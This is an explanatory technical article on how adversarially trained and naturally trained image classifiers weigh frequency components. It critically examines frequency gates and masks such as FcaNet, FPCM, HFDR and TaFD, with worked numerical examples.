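# Reading frequency-domain attention in adversarially robust and naturally trained image classifiers

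## What does it mean for an image classifier to weigh frequencies?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat, lorry or aeroplane. Its input is a grid of pixel values, which can also be described as a sum of wave patterns called frequency components. Low-frequency components vary slowly across the picture, as in a sky that darkens gradually towards the top, while high-frequency components vary quickly, as in the weave of a cloth. Adding all the components together reproduces every pixel exactly.

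We can therefore ask how much a classifier's answers depend on each frequency component. Researchers have mostly studied this in two kinds of network: natural models, trained only on unaltered images, and robust models, trained on images that an algorithm altered slightly to cause mistakes. Robust models withstand such alterations far better. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on these altered images biases a network towards low-frequency information, and many later papers repeat the claim. The claim's meaning depends on how one measures the dependence, and papers use "attention" for at least three different measurements.

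### Splitting a row of pixels into waves

A row of four pixels with brightness (7, 3, 3, 3) is the sum of its mean, 4, and two waves. The slow wave has amplitude 2, completes one cycle over the row, and adds (2, 0, −2, 0). The fast wave has amplitude 1, completes two cycles, and adds (1, −1, 1, −1). Weighing frequencies means multiplying these parts by chosen numbers before adding them up. If we halve the fast wave, the row becomes (6.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5).

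The discrete Fourier transform computes the parts. For a row $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the transform and its inverse are

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{j2\pi kn/N},$$

with $j = \sqrt{-1}$. Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its size, the amplitude, gives the strength of a wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. For (7, 3, 3, 3) the transform is (16, 4, 4, 4), or (4, 1, 1, 1) after division by four. The first entry is the mean and the third is the fast alternation. The slow wave occupies the second and fourth entries together, because a real-valued wave of this kind is a pair of complex ones, and two halves of size 1 make an amplitude of 2.

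Moving the bright pixel one place to the right gives the row (3, 7, 3, 3), whose transform is (16, −4j, −4, 4j). The amplitudes are the same as before, but the phases have changed, because phase encodes position. Multiplying a frequency by a positive number rescales its amplitude and leaves its phase unchanged, so a list of such weights doesn't show where in the picture the useful material is. Phase matters to human observers too. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* reports that when amplitude and phase were swapped between two classes of breast scan, visual after-effects followed the phase. That result was likely, however, because the two classes had similar amplitudes to begin with.

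The four-pixel row also shows that a frequency band is a poor proxy for an object in the image. A single bright pixel, the smallest possible object, contributes equally to every entry of the transform. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) cite the physicist Daniel Ruderman for the general point that objects are localized in space but spread over many frequency bands, where they overlap.

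Many studies instead use the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression and involves only cosines and real numbers. The Fourier transform treats the row as repeating endlessly, while the cosine transform treats it as if a mirror stood at each end. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reason with the Fourier transform but compute with the cosine transform, which they describe as keeping only the real part. This description is imprecise, because the two transforms can differ even when the Fourier result is real. The Fourier transform of (7, 3, 3, 3) is already real, yet the common, unscaled form of the cosine transform gives different values, roughly (16, 3.7, 2.8, 1.5). The mirror places a second bright pixel beside the first, and a spot two pixels wide contains less high-frequency variation than a spot one pixel wide.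 Two papers can therefore report different high-frequency shares for the same image because they use different transforms.

The convolution theorem states that multiplication in frequency is equivalent to convolution, a sliding weighted sum, in space, and vice versa. Halving the fast part of our row was therefore a filter that we could also apply by replacing each pixel with 0.875 of itself, plus 0.125 of each neighbour, minus 0.125 of the pixel two places away, with the row wrapping round at its ends. The theorem also implies that any layer that brightens some places in a picture and dims others mixes the picture's frequencies. For example, multiplying the uniform row (4, 4, 4, 4), which contains no waves, position by position by (1, ½, 1, ½) gives (4, 2, 4, 2), which has a mean of 3 and a fast alternation of amplitude 1 that the original row lacked.

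### Reading the spectrum of a picture

A picture needs waves in two directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write the transform of an image with $M \times N$ pixels as

$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

The pair $(u,v)$ counts how many cycles the wave completes down and across the image. Authors usually plot the amplitudes as a square heat map, often on a logarithmic scale, with the low frequencies shifted to the middle. The middle point then represents the mean brightness, distance from the middle gives the frequency, and direction gives the wave's orientation. Every other point has a matching point on the opposite side of the centre, like the pairs in the row. Plots of the cosine transform instead put the lowest frequency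 in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right.

The natural unit of frequency is cycles per image. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, so an image 32 pixels wide, the size used in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of photographs in ten categories, holds at most 16 cycles along either side. "High frequency" therefore means different things in different datasets. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies a band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that matters for human object recognition, but CIFAR-10 images are too small to contain it.

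Papers differ in the shape of the frequency cut-off as well as its position. Yin and colleagues use a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, that keeps a centred square of the spectrum with a stated width. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) does the same. On CIFAR-10, a square of width 8 keeps waves of up to about 4 cycles per image in each direction, which is 64 of the 1,024 entries in the spectrum. Chen and colleagues use a circle. At the setting they label 1.0, the circle just touches the edges of the spectrum, so it still removes the corners, which contain about a fifth of all entries.

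Dividing frequencies only into low and high can also hide how individual bands relate to robustness. In networks that Shao and colleagues trained to match recordings of human brain activity, robustness increased with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and on the 28–56 band, but decreased with reliance on the 7–14 band.

Photographs do not fill the spectrum evenly. In the 1990s Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. As Batterman and Woodward recount, the power of these images (the squared amplitude) fell with frequency $k$ as

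$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19,$$

so that each doubling of the frequency cut the power by a factor of about 3.5. Turning every pixel to pure black or white, which destroys most of the shading, moved $\eta$ only from 0.19 to 0.20. Ruderman's explanation is that the world consists of fairly uniform objects with sharp borders, at all apparent sizes, partly covering one another. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a similar exponent, close to 2, in 12,000 patches of other photographs, after averaging the two-dimensional spectrum around each ring to get a single curve. Papers that plot amplitude rather than power report a slope near −1 for the same fact.

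These are averages, and individual scenes can differ widely from them. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* reports amplitude slopes from −0.20 to −1.74 in one of the eye's light-sensitive channels. Doubling the frequency reduces the amplitude by about an eighth in the scene with the shallowest slope and by more than two thirds in the scene with the steepest.

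The uneven spectrum of photographs complicates every measurement of frequency reliance. Removing a few low-frequency components takes out far more energy than removing the same number of high-frequency ones, so a larger drop in accuracy may reflect only the greater loss of energy. Comparing octaves, which are bands whose upper limit is twice the lower, is fairer for this purpose. If power falls as the inverse square of frequency, the growing number of components in each octave offsets the fall, and every octave carries about the same energy.

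### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the problem is

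$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. Training is the outer minimum, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that the attacker may make, and its size is the perturbation budget. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An $\ell_2$ budget instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The Fourier transform preserves that sum up to a constant factor, so an $\ell_2$ budget allows as much change at one frequency as at another. But photographs contain much less at high frequencies, so the same change is proportionally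 much larger there.

No formula solves the inner maximum for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. During training, the altered images replace the originals, and the weights update as usual. By Danskin's theorem, this update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues used the update anyway, and the loss on adversarial images fell steadily in their experiments.

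Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with natural training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named, because the same adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

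PGD is also not always strong enough. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss. If a network multiplies all its output scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but its confidence gets so close to 100% that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases,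 robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower.

Robust models have improved a good deal since then, but they are still less accurate than natural models on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best natural model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Bunzel could compare 41 robust models in that category with natural models of exactly the same architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. Frequency studies tend to use smaller networks with wider gaps. For example, the natural and robust ResNet-18 networks of Huang and colleagues score 94.43% and 81.98% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Comparing the frequency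 reliance of a natural and a robust model therefore also means comparing a more accurate network with a less accurate one.

### Three meanings of "attention"

Some networks contain frequency gates. Each gate is a number, learned in training along with the network's other weights, that scales the features meant to represent one frequency band. Its value shows only the scaling learned for that band at that layer, since later layers can amplify features that the gate has reduced.

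An analyst computes other weights only after training, from outside the finished network. A frequency mask multiplies the frequency components of the input image, and the analyst looks for the mask that preserves or destroys the network's answer. A frequency score measures how much one component contributes to the output. Wang and colleagues, for instance, delete a component and record how far the chosen class's score falls. Both masks and scores describe how the finished model's output responds when part of the input changes.

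In its loosest use, "attention" means accuracy on filtered images. Under the heading "Frequency Attention", Huang and colleagues test their networks on low-passed images and write that the accuracy "reflects how much attention the models pay to low-frequency information". With a filter of width 8 on CIFAR-10, the robust model classifies 57.82% of the images correctly and the natural model 17.93%. With width 16, the figures are 78.63% and 46.71%. The natural model's low accuracy may mean that it relies on the high frequencies that the filter removes, or only that its training images included nothing so blurred.

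*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists several other ways to measure a classifier's reliance on frequencies: its error under noise of a single frequency, its accuracy after removing a single frequency component, and the distance to its decision boundary along cosine waves. "Frequency reliance" therefore has a definite meaning only when the measurement procedure is specified.

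The three kinds of number can conflict even for a trivial network. Suppose a classifier takes the two wave amplitudes of our row, 2 for the slow wave and 1 for the fast one. It multiplies the fast amplitude by a gate of 0.5, and a later layer doubles the result and adds the slow amplitude. The total is 3, and the classifier answers "bright spot" whenever the total exceeds 1.5. The gate gives the fast wave half weight. Deleting the fast wave lowers the total from 3 to 2, so the fast wave's score is 1, the same as in a network with neither the gate nor the doubling. Because 2 is still above 1.5, the answer stays correct on the filtered row, and accuracy on filtered images shows no dependence on the fast wave.

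## What do frequency weights built into a network measure?

A gate's value is easy to read because the network stores it or computes it on every pass, but its meaning is harder to establish. Later layers can undo a gate, as in the toy classifier above. The meaning also depends on what the gate multiplies and which values it can take. Researchers have used "frequency" weights that multiply a frequency, a whole feature channel, or a position in the picture. Some have also limited the range of their gates or added penalties, which partly determines the values read from them before training begins.

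Most of these gates act inside a convolutional network, which turns the image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. This grid has its own frequency spectrum, which is different from the input's. For example, if woven cloth fills a photograph, a channel that responds to cloth can be smooth even though the weave is a high-frequency pattern.

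### Switching input frequencies on and off

The simplest design puts the gates before the network, on the frequencies of the image itself. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Learning in the Frequency Domain* to reduce the data sent to the processor, and they worked only with naturally trained models. Their preprocessing follows JPEG in converting the image to one brightness and two colour components, cutting each into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, and applying the cosine transform to every block. For each component, it then collects the coefficients of the same frequency from all blocks into one channel, arranged by block position. Three components with 64 frequencies each give 192 channels. A 448 × 448 image becomes 192 grids of 56 × 56 numbers, which a ResNet-50 takes in place of pixels.

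A small module then turns each channel on or off. It averages each channel over all positions, mixes the 192 averages in a learned layer, and produces two numbers per channel that set the probabilities of "off" and "on". If the numbers are 7.5 and 2.5, the channel is off 75% of the time. The module draws a 0 or a 1 with these probabilities and multiplies the whole channel by it. A random draw has no gradient, so training uses the Gumbel-softmax reparameterization, which lets gradients pass through the sampling step.

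These gates do multiply frequencies, but only the frequencies within each eight-pixel block. The lowest-frequency channel holds the average of every block, so it is a 56 × 56 thumbnail of the photograph. It can contain waves of up to 28 cycles per image, which is finer detail than a CIFAR-10 image can hold. "Low frequency" in this design therefore means slow variation within a block, and it includes much of what other studies would call high frequency.

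The training loss decides how many gates stay open:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Acc}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{192} F(x_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Acc}}$ is the usual classification loss and $F(x_i)$ is 1 if channel $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Each open channel costs $\lambda$. A closed gate therefore means roughly that the channel reduced the classification loss by less than its price, given the other channels that were open. It doesn't mean that the channel was useless, and a different $\lambda$ gives a different count. With $\lambda = 0.1$, at least 80% of the channels had no more than a 3% chance of selection.

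The channels that stayed open were mostly low-frequency, and brightness channels stayed open more often than colour channels. Lower frequencies did not always stay open more often, though. In the colour components, channels 6 and 9 were open more often than the slightly lower channels 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues rescale each channel by its own mean and variance before feeding it to the network, so the greater energy of low frequencies in photographs can't by itself explain why the low-frequency channels stayed open.

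To test how much the exact selection matters, they also trained one network on the 24 channels that the gates had selected most often, and two more on 24 channels chosen by hand to form a square or a triangle at the low-frequency corner. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 77.166% for the learned selection, 77.196% for the square and 77.148% for the triangle. With all 192 channels it was 77.194%. The gates had found the right region of the spectrum, but which channels they selected within it made no measurable difference, so it means little that one particular gate was open and its neighbour closed.

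A method without gates supports the broad pattern. *Explicitly Increasing Input Information Density for Vision Transformers on Small Datasets* (2022) set all but one frequency channel to zero in a trained model, then rated the remaining channel using Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an input that support the model's answer. The paper describes the result as surprisingly consistent with the selection by Xu and colleagues' gates.

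### A frequency summary that scales a whole channel

FcaNet is often grouped with frequency-weighting designs, but its weights do not fall on frequencies. It extends channel attention, a common component that gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1. The standard version, SENet, first reduces each channel to its average, passes the averages through a small learned network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FcaNet*, observed that the average is, up to a constant factor, the lowest component of the cosine transform. They proposed to summarize some channels with other components instead:

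$$\text{Freq}_c = \sum_{h,w} X_{c,h,w}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi u}{H}(h+\tfrac12)\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi v}{W}(w+\tfrac12)\right), \qquad \tilde{X}_c = \text{att}_c\, X_c.$$

$X_c$ is channel $c$, a grid of $H \times W$ numbers, and $(u,v)$ is the frequency assigned to the channel's group. The small network takes all the summaries as input and outputs the weights $\text{att}$.

The design uses frequency only in the first equation, to summarise each channel. The second equation multiplies everything in the channel by the weight. Suppose a channel contains the row (7, 3, 3, 3), with mean 4, slow wave 2 and fast wave 1, and its weight is 0.6. The scaled row is (4.2, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8), with mean 2.4, slow wave 1.2 and fast wave 0.6. All three parts shrink by the same factor, whichever cosine wave the network used to compute the weight. A high weight on a channel with a high-frequency summary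 therefore can't show that the network favours high frequencies. The small network also mixes the summaries, so one channel's weight can depend on another channel's summary.

Qin and colleagues tested 49 cosine components separately. For each one, they took a trained ResNet-50, added channel attention that used only that component for all channels, and trained for 20 more epochs. The lowest component, which is the plain average, gave 76.69% accuracy on ImageNet, the highest gave 75.72%, and the other 47 fell between 76.19% and 76.55%. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that deep networks prefer low-frequency information. But the experiment only measures how well each component summarizes a channel for the purpose of choosing channel weights, and nearly all of them did about equally well.

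Using 16 components together improved accuracy to 78.57% in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, against 77.86% for SENet. Qin and colleagues credit the frequency content of the summaries. In *OrthoNets*, Salman, Gauch and colleagues (2023) suspected that the benefit came instead from the cosine waves being orthogonal, meaning that each one captures something the others miss. Many other sets of patterns are also orthogonal, so they generated random patterns, made them orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, and used them in place of the cosine waves. A random pattern responds to a mix of all frequencies, so its output doesn't correspond to any particular frequency.

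The random orthogonal patterns did about as well. On ImageNet they reached 78.47% in a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.07, and 75.22% in the smaller ResNet-34, where the best FcaNet had 75.02%. They were also ahead by 0.18 points on both a set of photographs of places and a set of bird photographs, though Salman and colleagues had also moved the attention module within the network for those tests. Without the Gram–Schmidt step, accuracy in the ResNet-50 fell to 76.77%, below SENet. This also explains why Qin and colleagues, who had not made their random patterns orthogonal, had earlier found them worse than cosine waves. FcaNet's gain is weak evidence about frequencies, because a version without them has nearly the same gain.

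### A gate that can only favour low frequencies

The Frequency Preference Control Module (FPCM) comes closer to what "frequency attention" suggests. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, designed it for adversarial training and placed one module after each stage of the network, a stage being a group of layers that work at the same resolution. The module takes the Fourier transform of every channel, multiplies it by a smooth low-pass filter $H(u,v)$ that falls from 1 at the centre of the spectrum towards 0, and transforms back. This gives a blurred version $\hat{x}$ of the channel $x$. The remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, contains the fast variation. The module then adds the two parts with weights that sum to one:

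$$\text{FPCM}(x) = \alpha\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \alpha = 0.5\cdot\text{sigmoid}(W^{T}x) + 0.5.$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the network learns $W$.

Suppose the filter keeps the mean and the slow wave of our row, so that $\hat{x}$ is (6, 4, 2, 4) and the remainder is (1, −1, 1, −1). With $\alpha = 0.7$ the output is (4.5, 2.5, 1.7, 2.5), which retains 70% of the mean and the slow wave and 30% of the fast wave. In general the module multiplies each frequency by $(1-\alpha) + (2\alpha-1)H(u,v)$, so unlike FcaNet's weights, $\alpha$ sets a balance between frequency bands. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the filter has no effect, and the module halves the channel.

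The formula for $\alpha$ confines it to values between 0.5 and 1. A value of 0.5 is neutral and anything higher favours low frequencies, so no training data could make the gate favour high ones. Bu and colleagues chose this range because earlier work had linked low frequencies to robustness. An average of 0.7 therefore has to be compared with 0.75, the middle of the range and the value $\alpha$ takes when the sigmoid's input is zero, before it is read as a strong preference for low frequencies.

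Bu and colleagues report the learned values for a robust WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10), a larger network common in this research. We calculated the last two columns below from their means.

| Stage | Mean α | Lowest and highest α | Sigmoid output, 2α − 1 | High-to-low ratio, (1 − α)/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6879 | 0.5393, 0.9648 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.7024 | 0.5354, 0.9777 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
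| 3 | 0.7697 | 0.7403, 0.8047 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Two of the three means lie below the middle of the range. The paper does not report the gates' starting values, but a value near 0.75 is plausible. If they started there, training moved the average gate in the first two stages towards neutral, giving high frequencies more weight than they had at the start. Bu and colleagues conclude that low-frequency signals matter most in deep layers, citing the rise in the mean with depth and the absence of any weight below 0.74 in the third stage. But the weights in that stage all lie between 0.74 and 0.80, with a variance of 0.0001, and would look much the same if the gates had started at 0.75 and barely moved.

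The module computes $\alpha$ separately for each image, so it could adapt to the picture, but the weights hardly change. The variance of a weight between images was usually below 0.0001 (a standard deviation below 0.01). Bu and colleagues infer that the module adjusts the model's general frequency characteristics and does not respond to individual images. This is hardly attention in the everyday sense, since the learned gate is nearly constant for each channel.

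That makes it natural to ask what happens if one simply sets the constant by hand. Bu and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same $\alpha$ for all channels and images:

| α | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 80.01 | 81.25 | 81.86 | 82.34 | 81.97 | 82.27 | 81.87 |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | 53.19 | 53.81 | 53.91 | 53.76 | 54.23 | 54.16 | 54.75 |

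At $\alpha = 0.1$ the module weights fast variation nine times as heavily as slow variation, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it does the reverse. Robust accuracy differs by about one point between these settings. It rises by only 0.32 points from the neutral setting of 0.5 to 0.9, and is slightly lower at 0.75 than at 0.5. The figures are averages of five runs, but differences this small are hard to interpret without a reported spread. Only $\alpha = 0$, which removes the mean of every channel, prevented the network from training properly.

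The neutral setting, which only halves the features, may itself improve robustness. Bu and colleagues do not name the training method behind this table, but its learned-gate figures nearly match those of their networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against consistent answers on altered images. Without the module, their TRADES network scored 52.53% under the same attack. If that is the right baseline, halving the features accounts for 1.38 of the 2.22 points gained, and a preference for low frequencies can't explain that part.

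The position of the cut-off had a larger effect than the weight $\alpha$, so looking only at $\alpha$ misses the more influential setting. Bu and colleagues control the cut-off with a number $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ removes more. With learned gates, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.125 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.34% to 55.34% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.56% to 80.32%.

The location of this cut-off is also unclear. The printed formula is $H = e^{-(D/2D_0)^2}$, where $D$ is the distance from the centre of the spectrum and $D_0$ is $\beta$ times the number of entries in the feature map. For a 32 × 32 map and $\beta = 0.125$, $D_0$ is 128. Every point in that spectrum is within 23 steps of the centre, so the filter would let through 99% of even the highest frequency. Since the results clearly change with $\beta$, the code presumably measures distance on another scale,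 but the paper gives no way to convert "low frequency" into cycles per image.

### A map of positions labelled by frequency

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, start from the opposite concern. They argue that adversarial training makes networks neglect useful high-frequency detail, and their module, High-Frequency Feature Disentanglement and Recalibration (HFDR), is supposed to recover it. It sits after the network's first convolutional layer. A high-pass filter borrowed from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, followed by a learned mixing of channels, extracts a high-frequency estimate $X_{HF}$ from the features $X$. Subtracting it leaves $X_{LF}$. The module then compares the two at every position of every channel:

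$$A_{HF} = \frac{\exp\left(g_{HF} + \log\sigma(X_{HF})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in \{LF,\,HF\}} \exp\left(g_j + \log\sigma(X_j)/\tau\right)}, \qquad A_{LF} = 1 - A_{HF}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharp the choice is, and $g$ is a noise term that Zhang and colleagues hold fixed for all samples. (The printed formula places the brackets around $\tau$ differently in the numerator and denominator. The form above uses the placement that makes the two maps sum to one.) If the two noise terms are equal and $\tau$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\sigma(X_{HF})$ divided by the sum of $\sigma(X_{HF})$ and $\sigma(X_{LF})$.

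The next step determines what the map means. The module does not go on with $X_{HF}$ and $X_{LF}$ themselves. It multiplies the original features by the maps, position by position:

$$f_{HF} = X \odot A_{HF}, \qquad f_{LF} = X \odot A_{LF}.$$

By the convolution theorem, this multiplication mixes the frequencies of $X$. A band filter would instead multiply the spectrum of $X$, and a high-pass filter would remove the mean and the slow waves. HFDR's map is a spatial mask that selects locations, including all the frequencies present at each one.

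We can work this through with the row (7, 3, 3, 3). If the filter works perfectly, $X_{HF}$ is (1, −1, 1, −1) and $X_{LF}$ is (6, 4, 2, 4). The simplified formula gives a map of about (0.42, 0.21, 0.45, 0.21), and multiplying the row by it gives (2.96, 0.64, 1.36, 0.64). This "high-frequency" part has a mean of 1.40, a slow wave of 0.80 and a fast wave of 0.76. The mask raises the fast wave's share, as intended, because it keeps 76% of the fast wave and only 35% of the mean. But the mean and the slow wave still make up most of the "high-frequency" part.

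In the example, the sigmoid also makes the map about twice as large where the fast wave is positive as where it is negative, even though the wave is equally strong at all four positions. A high value in the map therefore doesn't simply mean a lot of fast variation at that point.

After the split, a small three-layer network transforms $f_{HF}$, the module multiplies the result by $A_{HF}$ once more, and it adds $f_{LF}$ back. A penalty in the training loss controls the size of the map:

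$$\mathcal{L}_{FAR} = \frac{1}{N C}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\lVert A_{HF}^{(i,j)}\rVert}{\lVert 1 - A_{HF}^{(i,j)}\rVert} - \varpi\right|_p,$$

averaged over $N$ images and $C$ channels. It pulls the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency attention towards a preset target $\varpi$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. For a map with the same value $a$ everywhere, the target means $a/(1-a) = 0.1$, so $a$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. Anyone who averaged the finished map and found about 9% attention to high frequencies would mostly be reading this setting back.

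It is also unclear whether the penalty gives high-frequency attention more emphasis, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Where $X_{HF}$ and $X_{LF}$ are both near zero, both sigmoids are near one half, so is the map (again with equal noise terms), and the ratio is 1. From there, a target of 0.1 lowers the high-frequency map. The penalty would raise the map only if the ratio had already fallen below 0.1, and the paper does not report the ratio without the penalty. In the experiments, a larger target $\varpi$ typically reduced robust accuracy when the researchers combined HFDR with ordinary adversarial training, but generally increased it with MART, a variant that gives misclassified images extra weight.

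High accuracy from $f_{HF}$ alone is not strong evidence that high frequencies carry useful information, because $f_{HF}$ is a masked copy of all the features. A robust ResNet-18 that passed on only $f_{HF}$, before any recalibration, reached 76.54% clean accuracy, against 80.16% with the full features and 78.54% with $f_{LF}$ alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network can classify accurately from high-frequency features. But if the map were 1/11 everywhere, $f_{HF}$ would be the original features at a smaller scale, which later layers could amplify, and we would expect high accuracy whatever the high frequencies contained. Accuracy under AutoAttack is consistent with this explanation, at 46.27% for the "high-frequency" part and 46.13% for the "low-frequency" part. The "high-frequency" part should have done clearly worse if it consisted mainly of the frequencies that attacks are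 supposed to corrupt most.

Changing the definition of high frequency also had little effect. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.33% with the original steganalysis filter and 47.10% without the module. With a Fourier filter that removes a central square of the spectrum, it was 47.81% for width 8 and 47.60% for width 16.

### Opposite aims, similar gains

Both papers report that their module improves adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, FPCM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.43% to 51.87%, and HFDR raised it from 51.69% to 53.76%. FPCM's gain was larger in a ResNet-18, from 47.42% to 49.26%. The FPCM paper attributes the improvement to a stronger preference for low frequencies, while the HFDR paper attributes it to a weaker one.

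The weights do not support the idea that both accounts are right and the best balance lies between the two designs. FPCM, which is meant to favour low frequencies, gives the high part between 0.30 and 0.45 times the weight of the low part. HFDR, which is meant to restore high frequencies, has a target ratio of 0.1, which appears to give them a smaller share than FPCM does. But the two ratios are not comparable, because one weighs frequency bands and the other weighs copies of the same features at different positions, so we can learn little from the label on a weight.

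The gains are weak evidence about frequencies, because each module also adds learned layers or a new loss term. They are also similar in size to the differences between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues listed FPCM at 52.86% in their comparison, about a point above the figure Bu and colleagues had published for the same architecture and dataset. In that table, HFDR leads FPCM by 0.90 points, and HFDR's standard deviation between runs is 0.38. Newer modules are still compared with FPCM, including the one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

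### Masks that change with the attack

In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) make the weights depend on the kind of attack. They wanted one network to withstand both small pixel changes, which they found to be concentrated at higher frequencies, and attacks that shift an image's colours, which are mostly low-frequency. Training on both at once tends to improve one defence and weaken the other. TaFD first groups the known attacks by their frequency statistics, and a small classifier predicts which of six groups an incoming image belongs to. Special layers at the network's entrance and at the start of each stage use this prediction.

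Such a layer has six "experts", each a separate convolution with its own mask. It takes the Fourier transform of the features, multiplies it by the masks, and transforms back. The value of expert $k$'s mask at frequency $\omega$ is

$$M_k(\omega; k^*) = \frac{\exp(S_k(\omega; k^*))}{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\exp(S_i(\omega; k^*))},$$

where $k^*$ is the predicted group and $S_k$ is a smooth learned function. Only the expert that matches the prediction contributes to the output. Like FPCM's gate and unlike HFDR's map, these masks multiply frequencies directly, and they leave the phases unchanged.

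The masks' construction still limits what a reader can learn from them. At each frequency the six masks sum to one, so their average is 1/6, and a value of 0.2, which might look like strong suppression, is slightly above average. A value near zero doesn't remove a frequency from the network, because an ordinary convolution runs alongside the experts and receives the unmasked features. The functions $S_k$ are sums of ten smooth basis patterns, and along any direction from the centre of the spectrum they are polynomials of at most third degree, so they can't pick out several narrow bands. The masks also change with the predicted attack, so the network has no single frequency preference.

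Xie and colleagues measured what the masks contribute by removing them while keeping the experts. On CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, average accuracy over seven attacks fell from 31.9% to 29.4%. It fell more, to 26.0%, when they removed the attack prediction so that all images took the same path. The effect of the masks depended on the attack. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, accuracy was 33.8% with them and 23.6% without. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the type most frequency studies use, accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 was slightly lower with the masks (13.6%) than without them (15.1%).

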